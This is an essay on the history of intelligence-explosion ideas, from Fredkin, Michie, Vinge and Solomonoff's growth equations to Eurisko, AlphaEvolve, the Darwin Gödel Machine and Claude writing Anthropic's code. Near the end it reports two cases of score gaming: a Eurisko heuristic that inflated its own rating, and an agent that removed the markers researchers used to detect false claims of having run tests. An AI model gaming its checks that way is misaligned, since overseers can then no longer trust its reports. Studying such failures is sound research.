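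Fredkin argued that cheap hardware would make self-improving machines possible. He claimed that a five-dollar machine now outperformed one that had cost five million dollars twenty years before. That is a millionfold gain in computing power per dollar, or a doubling every year. Before long, he argued, a paper boy could buy the necessary computer with his savings, and a lone genius could build on other people's work and complete a self-improving machine in private.

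Fredkin's comparison with human history is less convincing. Besides thinking, people spent those tens of thousands of years waiting for harvests, digging mines, bringing up children and repeating failed experiments. A machine that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait for crops to grow. It might redo the history of mathematics in hours, but the history of medicine would take longer, because patients would not respond to treatment any faster.

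Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT computer scientist, rejected the idea of a race between people and machines. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He also denied that intelligence is one quantity that can be measured apart from a particular domain. This is a direct objection to Fredkin, whose machine "a million times smarter than you" would have to be smarter at something in particular. A calculator is already millions of times faster than a person at arithmetic, but people haven't lost control of anything as a result. The self-improvement loop requires machines to get better at improving machines, and greater speed doesn't show that they will.

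Fredkin replied to Weizenbaum that stopping was impossible because somebody would do the work, and he thought the Russians already were. He proposed instead to develop artificial intelligence in whatever way promised to be best for all of society. But if rivals can't agree to stop, it is unclear why they would agree on that. His objection to McCarthy's suggestion that people ask an artificial intelligence what to do was stronger. He pointed out that it assumes the right people have one first. Good's 1982 idea has the same weakness.

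### Michie and the human window

Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good during the Second World War and later led research on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, feared that machines might use methods that work but that nobody can follow. This could happen without a self-improvement loop or superhuman intelligence.

In *Human Window on the World*, Michie (1985) gave the example of a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977. It played the ending in which a king and queen face a king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending, so he had the computer work backwards through all four million positions and store the best move for each in a table. Chess masters found the program's play baffling, and they could learn little by asking about it because the table contained no reasons for the moves.

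Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, treated intelligibility as a further requirement on machine learning, alongside results that are more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster. Alen Shapiro showed in a thesis that programs could sometimes meet this requirement. Earlier programs that derived rules from examples had produced rules "opaque to the user". Shapiro broke the problem into parts, had an expert supply examples for each, and obtained rules that people could understand and that classified some quite complex chess endings correctly. This result is encouraging, but chess endings are a narrow domain, and an expert was available to divide up the problem.

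Michie and Johnston (1984) argued in *The Creative Computer* that unless the computer systems of the following decade fitted the "human window", they would become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control". Engineers would have to aim for processes that people can comprehend rather than the most economical use of machinery. But a company or an army that insists on understanding its systems may lose to one that doesn't, a pressure Ellul had described thirty years earlier.

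The same book gives Michie and Johnston's estimate that between 1955 and 1985 the hardware performance a given sum would buy grew a millionfold, while programmers became only 3.6 times as productive. Hardware performance doubled about every eighteen months and programmers' output about every sixteen years. (At that rate hardware improves ten-thousandfold in twenty years, which suggests that Fredkin's millionfold was too high.) Programmers were using these faster computers, so the gain in speed had done little to help them write programs. One could conclude that the returns from better hardware are poor, or that people were the bottleneck and that a machine able to write programs would remove it. Michie and Johnston drew the second conclusion and called for automatic programming.

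Michie and Johnston were confident that computers would eventually create knowledge that people had been unable to find and use it to control poverty, hunger and disease, though they thought this would take a long time. "Without it," they wrote of the new technology, "we may have no future at all." Twelve years earlier, Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had mocked the standard essay on his subject, which credits computers with having saved the social order from collapse, then cautions about certain problems. Michie and Johnston followed that pattern quite closely, except that they placed the rescue in the future.

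Bolter (1984) raised a more practical doubt about how widely the gains would spread. He pointed out that a breakthrough in computer chess would put only a few masters out of work, and that America was about to have so many doctors that it might not need computers to diagnose illness. He also expected it to be a long time before a home computer could reliably summarize the *New York Times*. In an imagined conversation that Michie and Johnston published the same year, a researcher announces that a student has just written a program to summarize a newspaper. Both could be right, since a program may work in a laboratory years before people can rely on one at home.

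### Vinge's opaque future

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its lasting name, the singularity, in a column for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the central passage in its entry *Singularity*. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

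Vinge's evidence in the passage was that he and other novelists could not write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to slow progress down. He offered no growth curve and no date more exact than "soon". In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, he explained that after human-equivalent intelligence the "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, so its results would be in some sense unknowable.

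Change can be unpredictable without being too fast for people to keep up with. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted the world of 1900, but the people who lived through that century mostly kept up with it. Other writers soon merged the two ideas. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, M. Stiegler described a time when technology would change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". Stiegler credited this idea to Vinge, although it was Toffler's thesis.

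Minsky returned to self-improving programs in an afterword to Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky 1984, the "Society of Mind" version). He predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would express their intentions through words, gestures or examples, and huge programs would work out the details. He thought it dangerous to let any servant choose how to reach a goal, because the servant may misunderstand the goal and people may find out too late. He also considered people poor judges of what they want, and suggested that many, given three wishes by a genie, would use the first to ask what they should wish for.

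In 1984 Minsky argued that the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs to make themselves "increasingly powerful" through learning and self-evolution. People would be tempted to do this partly to save themselves the trouble of working out their own desires. Once machines were that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their own goals ahead of people's. Minsky had mentioned control almost in passing in 1966, but it was now the centre of his argument, and he said little about pace.

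### Drexler's factories and Moravec's descendants

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler answered the objection about waiting for the harvest. The book is mainly about "assemblers", hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom. Drexler distinguished machines that imitate human conversation from machines that do engineering, and argued that the second kind would be enough to transform technology. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so he suggested that a brainlike electronic device might also think about a million times faster, completing a year's thought in 32 seconds. Automated engineers would design better assemblers and computers, which assemblers would build quickly and cheaply.

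This account is the fullest in the period of how gains in machine design could spread to technology in general, because it covers faster building as well as faster thinking. It also depends on a second invention, the assembler, which is as speculative as the first. Without assemblers, ordinary factories would soon be unable to keep up with the new designs.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on trends in computing power. Published forecasts were rare at the time. A collection mentioned by Muehlhauser has only three predictions of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and thought that the slow pace of biological evolution would then no longer limit their development. A later essay, *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, argues that commercial demand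 would drive progress. Robots with the intelligence of insects find a few profitable uses, these encourage more research, and mass production should then speed up progress a great deal.

Moravec accepted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition. He argued for building them anyway, in a passage from *Mind Children* that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. Sooner or later, he reasoned, a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will strike. Larger disasters are rarer, and a bigger, more capable culture can survive larger ones, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of "surviving forever".

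The mathematics is sound. If a culture runs a constant 10% risk of destruction each century, its chance of lasting 44 centuries is under 1%, and it will certainly be destroyed eventually. If growth halves the risk every century, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, its chance of surviving forever is about 81%. But the calculation leaves out the risk from the machines themselves, which Moravec had just conceded. That risk comes early, before growth has made anyone safer. The calculation also counts a culture made up entirely of machines as a survivor. This troubled Moravec less than it might trouble others, because he regarded such machines as humanity's children.

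The table separates the claim that machines would surpass people from the claim that change would outpace them.

| Writer | Would machines surpass people? | Would change outpace people? | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1966 and 1984 | Yes | Not stated, though self-improvement would be "rapid" | None in these texts |
| Good, 1970 and 1982 (partly at second hand) | Yes | Not the main worry, which was control | A few decades |
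| Fredkin, 1979 (interview) | Yes | Yes | Hours, once the machines start getting smart |
| Michie, 1982–85 | In finding some solutions | Yes, through complexity more than speed | Trouble within a decade |
| Vinge, 1983 | Yes | Yes, in that people could no longer understand the world | "Soon" |
| Drexler, 1986 | Yes, in engineering | Yes | Thought about a million times faster |
| Moravec, 1988 (partly at second hand) | Yes | Yes, by outgrowing biological evolution | Human-level robots within fifty years |

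## What does Solomonoff's growth model of 1985 show?

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) is a five-page article that contains a list of milestones, some dates and, unlike the forecasts above, two equations. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls it arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity.

Ray Solomonoff worked mostly outside universities, and from 1970 he ran a one-man company called Oxbridge Research. His main contribution was a theory of prediction that gives the most weight to explanations that can be written as short computer programs, as Gács and Vitányi explain in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011). He had worried about thinking machines since his student days. Grace Solomonoff writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) that he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities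 and dangers of cybernetics, and that nobody responded. In 1967 he wrote that artificial intelligence would probably be "a sudden occurrence" and that many people should think about the problems before they arose (quoted in Dowe, *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, 2013).

### Seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of artificial intelligence into seven milestones, of which only A had happened by 1985.

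| Milestone | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting founds the field | 1956 |
| B | Researchers find a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine can read almost any English text and use what it has read | About the same time as C |
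| E | A machine solves problems about as well as a person, in the fields it was built for | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines match the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Machines have many times that community's capacity | After about 11 years of steady spending on machine researchers |

He called C "a critical point", but nobody was close to reaching it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had not yet got his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff thought B was the main bottleneck. Few people worked on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from many facts about one field) was drawing graduate students away from it.

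Hall expected B, a general theory of problem solving, to come late. Engineers built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of thermodynamics, and Hall thought working artificial intelligence would probably precede its theory too. So far Hall has been right about the order, since large language models learn from nearly any English text and there is still no accepted theory of this kind.

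### The equations

The model starts when a machine researcher as good as a human one becomes available. The size of the computer science community, c, includes both people and machines, with the human community counting as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys, x, starts at 1. Yearly spending on machine researchers, R, is scaled so that spending at R = 1 for one year at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

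The spending equation is dc/dt = Rx. The community grows by whatever the year's money will buy.

The progress equation is d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where c is the size of the community, so a larger community improves computers proportionately faster. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone (c = 1) would double x every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. The doubling time is therefore 4/c years, which falls to two years once the machines match the humans (c = 2).

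To combine the two, write the progress equation as dx/dt = Acx and divide the spending equation by it. This gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), or c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1). Multiplying by A and adding R turns the right-hand side into Rx, which is dc/dt, so

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic. The time c takes to rise from 1 to infinity is the integral of 1/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] over that range. For large c the integrand shrinks like 2/(Ac²), which is fast enough to keep the integral finite. At c = 1 it equals 1/R, which is also finite as long as there is some spending. So for any positive R, however small, c reaches infinity at a definite date. If R is zero, nobody buys any machines and c stays at 1.

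The integral has an exact answer. When R is above A/2, set k = √(2R/A − 1), and the time is (2/(Ak)) arctan k. When R is below A/2, set m = √(1 − 2R/A), and the time is (1/(Am)) ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]. Solomonoff's printed figures are slightly too high:

| R | Printed time to infinity (years) | Exact time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) cites the journal article and gives the same three figures, so the errors are probably Solomonoff's own and not a copyist's. Each error is about a tenth of a year, and the errors grow slightly as R falls. Solomonoff may have had a computer solve the equation in small time steps, a method that always lags a little behind a curve that bends upwards. The errors don't affect his argument.

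The amount of money spent has surprisingly little effect on the timing. Cutting R from 1 to 0.01, a hundredfold budget cut, delays infinity by only 17 years. For small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long the human community alone needs to make computing ten times cheaper. A poor country or a small company would also reach that point by waiting for prices to fall.

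Most of the change comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the machines take 5.3 of the eleven years to match the human community. The combined community reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the infinity point.

In Solomonoff's equations, machines make computers cheaper, and people use the savings to buy more machines of the same ability. Milestone C plays no part, and no program improves its own methods. The explosion comes from the growing number of machines, whereas in Chalmers's version of the idea the designers themselves run faster and faster. Solomonoff stressed that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal but copying its memory into the next costs very little, and his explosion depends on this difference. Self-improvement might be needed to reach Milestone E, but after that this growth could continue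 without it.

### Why 2036?

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, the same machines would cost about a thousandth as much in 2025, or $100 million. He took that as the starting point of the equations. Spending $10 million a year makes R equal to 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" about eleven years later, in 2036. He thought infinity "a bit high" but considered it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold by then, reaching Milestone G.

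The milestones imply a much wider range. If "a few years" means three, and G comes eleven years after F, Solomonoff's shortest intervals give 2015 and his longest give 2069. (If "a few years" means ten, as in the notes to an online transcription, the range is 2022 to 2076.) Sandberg instead starts the equations at Milestone E, which would make the dates about ten years earlier. This fits the equations better because they begin with no machine researchers. Nearly all of the spread comes from Milestone B. The date of 2036 assumes that the software will be ready by 2025, which Solomonoff's hardware estimate does not support.

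*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) lists Solomonoff among the writers who argued that cheap hardware would arrive first and suitable software within about two decades. That describes how he arrived at 2036, but it is a little unfair to his 1985 paper as a whole, because he named a missing theory as the bottleneck.

Two of Solomonoff's hardware figures were badly wrong. He assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years, which would have made it about 90 times cheaper between 1985 and about 2011. By Hall's estimate, it became 152,000 times cheaper, halving about every eighteen months. Michie and Johnston estimated the same rate for the thirty years before 1985, so Solomonoff's figure was already too slow when he wrote. He also seems to have greatly underestimated how much computing a brain does. Hall projected that human-level hardware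 would cost $1 million in 2013 and $1,000 in 2026. Solomonoff's assumptions imply $10,000 in 2025, which is fairly close because the two errors mostly cancel.

The hardware date means little without the software. Correcting only the halving time, to eighteen months, means that a thousandfold fall in price takes fifteen years, so the equations would start in 2000. A would rise to 0.462, and with R = 0.1 the model would reach infinity in 5.6 years, around 2006. This did not happen, because no machine had reached Milestone E, so there was none worth copying ten thousand times.

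Solomonoff himself later used the faster rate. In the abstract of a talk, he put the halving time at about 18 months. He hesitated to name a date for the singularity but would be "much surprised if it took as much as 20 years". Solomonoff dates the talk to 2003 in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, while Hall dates it to 2006. Twenty years have passed since both dates, and no infinity point has occurred.

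### If each doubling is harder than the last

Solomonoff expected his equations to break down before the infinity point, most likely because the cost of computing would stop falling so fast. Past progress had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He foresaw enough new ones for "several more orders of magnitude" but admitted that he had only faith in progress beyond that. His forecast relied heavily on that faith, because for the community to grow a hundredfold with R = 0.1, computing would have to become about 8,700 times cheaper in eleven years, on top of the thousandfold fall in cost before 2025.

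But costs don't have to stop falling for the explosion to fail. Each doubling of x might simply take more research than the one before. To allow for this, replace the progress equation with

d(ln x)/dt = Acx⁻ᵇ.

Each doubling of x now takes 2ᵇ times as much research as the last. If b is 0, this is Solomonoff's equation. If b is 1, the required research doubles every time.

The same steps as before show what happens. Since dx/dt is now Ac times x to the power 1 − b, dividing the spending equation by it gives c dc = (R/A)xᵇ dx. Integrating shows that once x is large, c² grows in proportion to x to the power b + 1, so c grows in proportion to x to the power (b + 1)/2. Putting this back into the equation for dx/dt and adding the exponents gives

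dx/dt ∝ x^((3 − b)/2).

Sandberg explains that, in equations of this kind, a quantity reaches infinity in finite time only if its growth rate is proportional to a power of itself greater than 1. In Solomonoff's model that power is (3 − b)/2, which is greater than 1 exactly when b is less than 1. Growth is exponential when b equals 1 and slower than exponential when b is greater than 1.

| b | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | What happens when R = 0.1 |
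|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | Infinity after 11 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | Infinity after 26 years |
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | Infinity after about 147 years |
| 1 | 2 times | Exponential growth, with the doubling time settling at 5.3 years |
| 2 | 4 times | x eventually grows only as the square of time |

A runaway can therefore happen even if the problems get a fair amount harder, because the machines multiply at the same time. But if b is 0.9, four generations of people would have time to get used to the change, so a b below 1 doesn't by itself show that people will be unable to keep up.

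Solomonoff's calibration doesn't show how large b is in practice. He treated the four-year halving time as the work of a community of constant size, but computer science had been growing for decades. If b were 0.5, a community that grew by 9% a year would produce the same steady four-year halving, and so would one that grew by 19% a year if b were 1. Telling these cases apart requires counting the researchers as well as measuring the steady fall in prices up to 1985.

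Hall made a partial count for the American semiconductor industry. Over about fifteen years, its research spending stayed near $12.75 billion a year, and the number of staff outside production fell from 93,000 in 1997 to 62,000 in 2007. Meanwhile, computing per dollar grew faster than exponentially. Taken at face value, this suggests that doublings were not getting harder, or that better design software made up for the added difficulty. But, as Hall notes, chipmaking expanded considerably in other regions over the same period, notably in Asia. Work done there also helped make computers cheaper, so a count that omits it will make each doubling look easier than it was.

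Rescher's law, which Sandberg mentions, is much less encouraging. It holds that the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total research spending. If each doubling of computing power counts as a fixed number of such findings, the law is equivalent to the modified equation with some positive b. The law alone doesn't determine whether b is above or below 1.

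### Money, factories and copies

Constant spending is a cautious assumption. If machine researchers were so productive, investors would probably spend more each year, and the infinity point would come sooner. It would make a larger difference if buyers stopped buying once the community had grown to ten times its original size. Then c would stay at 10 and, with b at 0, computing power per dollar would grow very fast but only exponentially, doubling about every five months.

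Hall objected that the model uses up infinite physical resources in a finite time. This is true of the simplified version in Hall's own chapter, where each new generation of machines costs a fixed sum and the generations arrive ever faster. Solomonoff's equations instead fix the amount spent per year. At $10 million a year, total spending is about $110 million, and the last few dollars of it buy an infinite amount of computing.

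A stronger objection from Hall is that designing better computers is only one part of making them. Factories also have to be built, and raw materials and finished machines moved, and any of these jobs could become a bottleneck. The progress equation leaves out these delays. When the community is a hundred times its original size, the price of computing has to halve every two weeks, and no company can re-equip a chip factory in that time. Hall estimated that a unit of capital takes about fifteen years to produce its own equivalent, which keeps economic growth near 5% a year. Until factories can be built much faster, the time it takes to build them will limit progress well before the infinity point.

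The spending equation also assumes that the work of machine researchers simply adds up, so that ten thousand human-level machines do as much as ten thousand people. Solomonoff reconsidered this at the end of the article. He now thought that brain-equivalent hardware might cost three to ten times his estimate, which on its own would delay the starting point by 6 to 13 years. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least the same factor. Human scientists can share their ideas only through talk and writing, whereas the parts of one large machine could have full and rapid access to each other. A machine n times as large should therefore get much more than n times as much done.

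This afterthought affects whether growth explodes as well as when. Suppose a community of size c makes progress in proportion to cᵖ instead of c. Solomonoff expected p to be above 1. Repeating the derivation with this change shows that growth explodes if b is less than p, so teams that work together unusually well can overcome steeper rises in difficulty. But p could also be below 1. Ten thousand copies of one machine have the same training and may have the same ideas, and human researchers already often duplicate each other's work. If p were 0.5, growth would explode only if b were below 0.5. Solomonoff gave a reason for expecting p to be above 1 but no measurement, and it's hard to see how he could have had one in 1985.

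### A century of inventions in one year

To show what Milestone G would feel like, Solomonoff listed the main scientific and technical advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, space travel, nuclear power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. Any one of them, he wrote, might take a person years to understand. He expected a scientific community a hundred times as large as that of 1985 to cause a "future shock" as great as if they had all arrived in a single year.

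Solomonoff went from a hundred times as much computer science to a hundred times as much science without explaining how. His equations describe the computer science community, as Sandberg points out. A hundred such communities of ten thousand people each would equal a million researchers, fewer than the scientists and engineers the United States and the Soviet Union already had together. Taken literally, the equations would close this gap in a few more weeks, but he did not trust them so near the point where they reach infinity.

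If a community were a hundred times as large as all of present science, "a century in a year" might be an underestimate. Science was much smaller in 1885 than in 1985. If the number of scientists had doubled every fifteen years, as Toffler said the scientific literature did, the century's research would amount to about 21 years' work at the 1985 level. A community a hundred times larger could do that work in about eleven weeks, provided that discoveries had become no harder to make. But like Fredkin's machines, it would still have to wait for slow physical work, such as testing rockets.

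Solomonoff then suggested that the machines could help people cope by explaining each new technology in terms they understand, using the better knowledge of the human mind that he expected from Milestone B. If a technology could not be explained, he thought people would be "foolish indeed" to use it in any way. This is good advice, but people would still need time to read the explanations, and competitors would be as tempted to ignore it as to ignore Michie's call for systems that people can follow.

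The machines could also predict the social effects of a decision before people made it. Solomonoff acknowledged that the predictor might lack the best model or enough computing power, and that quantum mechanics rules out complete accuracy. People might also feed it selected data or ask questions in a way that biases the answer. The worst problem is that publishing a prediction can change what happens. Sometimes no published prediction would come true. In other cases, any of several could come true because people had heard it, such as one that many people will be hurt and another that nobody will. Solomonoff proposed giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for choosing between them, or having a person decide which to publish. Since that choice would also determine the outcome, this remedy for the pace of change could give a machine or one official a great deal of control.

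Solomonoff didn't promise that people would use these predictions wisely. His example was nuclear energy, which he thought had brought the United States neither military security nor cheap power, although people had had many years to think about how to use it. This example is awkward for an argument about speed, because if people can handle a technology badly even with decades to adjust, slowing down other technologies would not be enough to make people handle them well.

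## Have machines been able to improve their own methods?

The two attempts at a self-improving machine that Solomonoff mentioned in 1985, the General Problem Solver and Eurisko, stalled for different reasons.

Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver in 1957. The program picked out a difference between its present position and its goal, then looked in a table for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If something prevented the operation, removing the obstacle became a smaller problem of the same type. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which driving would reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so the father must first get one from a garage.

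A person had to supply the list of differences, their order of importance and the table. *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, a 1960 paper, proposed that the program work these out itself, treating the search for a good list of differences as another problem to solve. The program could start with a poor list and add, drop or alter entries until the list passed certain tests, one of which was that each operation should affect only a few of the differences. Minsky recommended this approach six years later, but it remained largely a proposal. The version that George Ernst and Newell described in a 1969 book could handle eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and some simple integrals, but a person still supplied the differences and the table for each.

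### Heuristics that act on heuristics

Lenat wrote his first well-known program, AM, to discover mathematics. According to his 1976 Stanford thesis, it started with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he supplied. Each concept was a record with a number for how interesting it was and labelled slots for details such as its definition, known examples and more general versions. The program kept a list of tasks, always took the most promising one, and ran whichever heuristics applied. The heuristics filled in slots, created new concepts and added more tasks.

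One heuristic in Lenat's program AM was to look at the inputs for which a function gives an extreme result. For a function that lists a number's divisors, this picks out the numbers with unusually few. Only the number 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM also arrived at multiplication, unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Then the quality of its finds fell. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written with sets in mind and which worked less well for numbers. A program that kept finding new concepts would therefore also need to find new heuristics.

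Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko to improve its own heuristics. It stored them in the same kind of record as concepts, with separate slots for when a heuristic applies, what it does, its past results and its worth. Anything that could act on a mathematical function could therefore act on a heuristic too.

Under one general heuristic, for instance, the program tries narrower versions of any operation that has given a few good results but mostly bad ones. Suppose AM's rule about extreme results has given good results for functions of numbers but wasted time on functions of sets. The general heuristic adds the task of specializing the rule to the list. Other heuristics choose a slot to change, such as the one for conditions, and replace "any function" with "any function of numbers". The program stores the result as a new heuristic with a provisional worth, which rises or falls with what it produces.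 If the general heuristic itself gives mostly bad results, it meets its own condition, so the program can specialize that too. This was a working example of what Good had called learning at type II, in which a machine improves the procedure it uses to make improvements.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko became famous through a science-fiction war game, Traveller. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron contest, each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave Eurisko the long and complicated rules, had it fight simulated battles overnight, and reviewed the results each morning to weed out poor ideas. He won the 1981 national championship with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while other players preferred fewer, nimbler ships. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet that destroyed its own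 damaged ships so they would not slow the rest. He stopped entering after the organizers reportedly threatened to end the contest if he came back.

Eurisko found at least one heuristic of its own. Lenat reported in 1983 that, under this heuristic, the best choice in designing a fleet is usually almost, but not quite, the most extreme one, so the fleet had 96 ships when the contest's rules allowed 100. But he gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The contest is a doubtful test of self-improvement because a person decided every morning which discoveries to keep. The contest's rules also contained loopholes that any thorough computer search might have found.

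Some of Eurisko's changes to itself made it worse. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth rating because, as Lenat discovered, it looked for concepts that had already proved valuable and added its own name to the list of heuristics that had helped to create them. Another recommended deleting every heuristic that the program had created, and happened to be among the first deleted. Good had warned in 1959 that a machine has to recognize when it has improved. Eurisko had only a numerical rating to represent improvement, and a program that can change itself can raise its rating without getting better at anything.

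Most of Eurisko's good heuristics were still the ones Lenat had written. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and worked on it for decades.

### Why did AM work at all?

Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, offered an explanation in their 1983 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM created new concepts by making small changes to short definitions in the programming language Lisp, which suits elementary mathematics very well. For example, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal by the same test. Deleting the condition about first items leaves a test of whether both lists run out at the same time, and therefore whether they have the same length, which is the idea behind counting.

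AM's heuristics were long pieces of Lisp, and a small change to one of them nearly always produced nonsense. Eurisko was meant to fix this by dividing each heuristic into slots, short parts that were meaningful on their own. If Lenat and Brown were right, a program can improve itself only when somebody has found a language in which small changes turn one good idea into another. This was discouraging, because people would have to find a new language whenever the program moved to a new subject.

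Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna doubted that AM had done as much as Lenat's thesis suggested. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), they compared the thesis's general description of the program with its detailed account of what the program did. They found that the general description attributed everything to a few simple principles, while in the detailed account important steps depended on code written for a particular purpose. For example, the step from lists of equal length to numbers relied on a heuristic so specialized that it was hard to see what else it could be for. The thesis also lacked the detail needed to rebuild the program, so other researchers could not tell how much of the mathematics came from AM and how much from Lenat's preparations.

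An evolutionary program tries many variants of a solution, keeps the better ones, and changes or combines them to make the next batch. Normally a person decides how to make the changes. In his 1987 thesis on "learning how to learn", Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, proposed evolving that method as well. A second population of programs would change the first, a third would change the second, and so on with no fixed top level. A program at any level would count as good if the programs it produced turned out to be good.

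Schmidhuber's 1987 design tests for improvement at every level, but each added level multiplies the number of trials. If it takes a hundred trials to judge how well a program makes changes, it takes ten thousand to judge a program one level further up. The computers of 1987 could do this only for tiny problems. Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine of 2003, avoids the trials by rewriting itself only when it has proved that the new version will do better. But such proofs were far beyond what anyone could produce for a real program at work in the world.

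### Programs that rewrite programs

Reports of machines improving themselves now cover three very different things. A program can rewrite its own code, a model can help people build the model that will replace it, and models could one day do the whole job without people, including choosing the problems and judging the results. Researchers have shown the first on a small scale and the second on a large scale, but nobody has yet shown the third.

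Two systems from May 2025 revived the evolutionary approach, using a language model to propose changes instead of making them at random. This largely solves the problem that Lenat and Brown described. Because the model was trained on an enormous amount of human code, its changes usually make sense, and nobody has to invent a special language first.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose edits to a program. An automatic test scores each result, and the better versions go into a database that the models draw on for further edits. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case on Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, and it sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini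 by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

By cutting training time by 1%, AlphaEvolve helped to train successors of the models it runs on, creating a weak feedback loop. If every generation cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take about seventy generations, and each generation takes months. Faster training also doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding such savings.

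The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, modifies its own code. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent proposes a change to this program. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and, if the agent still works, adds it to an archive from which the system picks agents to modify next. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes included better editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best.

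In a comparison run that bears on whether each gain speeds the next, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent, rather than its improved successors, make every change. The final score was lower, so the better agents were also somewhat better at making improvements. But the language model inside the agent, which supplies most of the system's ability, never changed, and this limited how far the agents could improve. The old problem of programs gaming their scores also returned. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have run tests that they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such false claims.

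### Claude at Anthropic

Evidence that models help to build their successors comes mainly from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to internal figures that its policy institute published in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase that May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

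The institute concedes that eight times as much code means much less than eight times as much progress. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and that Claude lets them write it eight times as fast. The same work then takes 56% as long as before, so they are only 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant code would only make them twice as fast. Researchers can also change what they do, for instance by choosing projects that need a lot of code now that it takes less time to write. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organization METR, tried several standard economic models and found that in all of them coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

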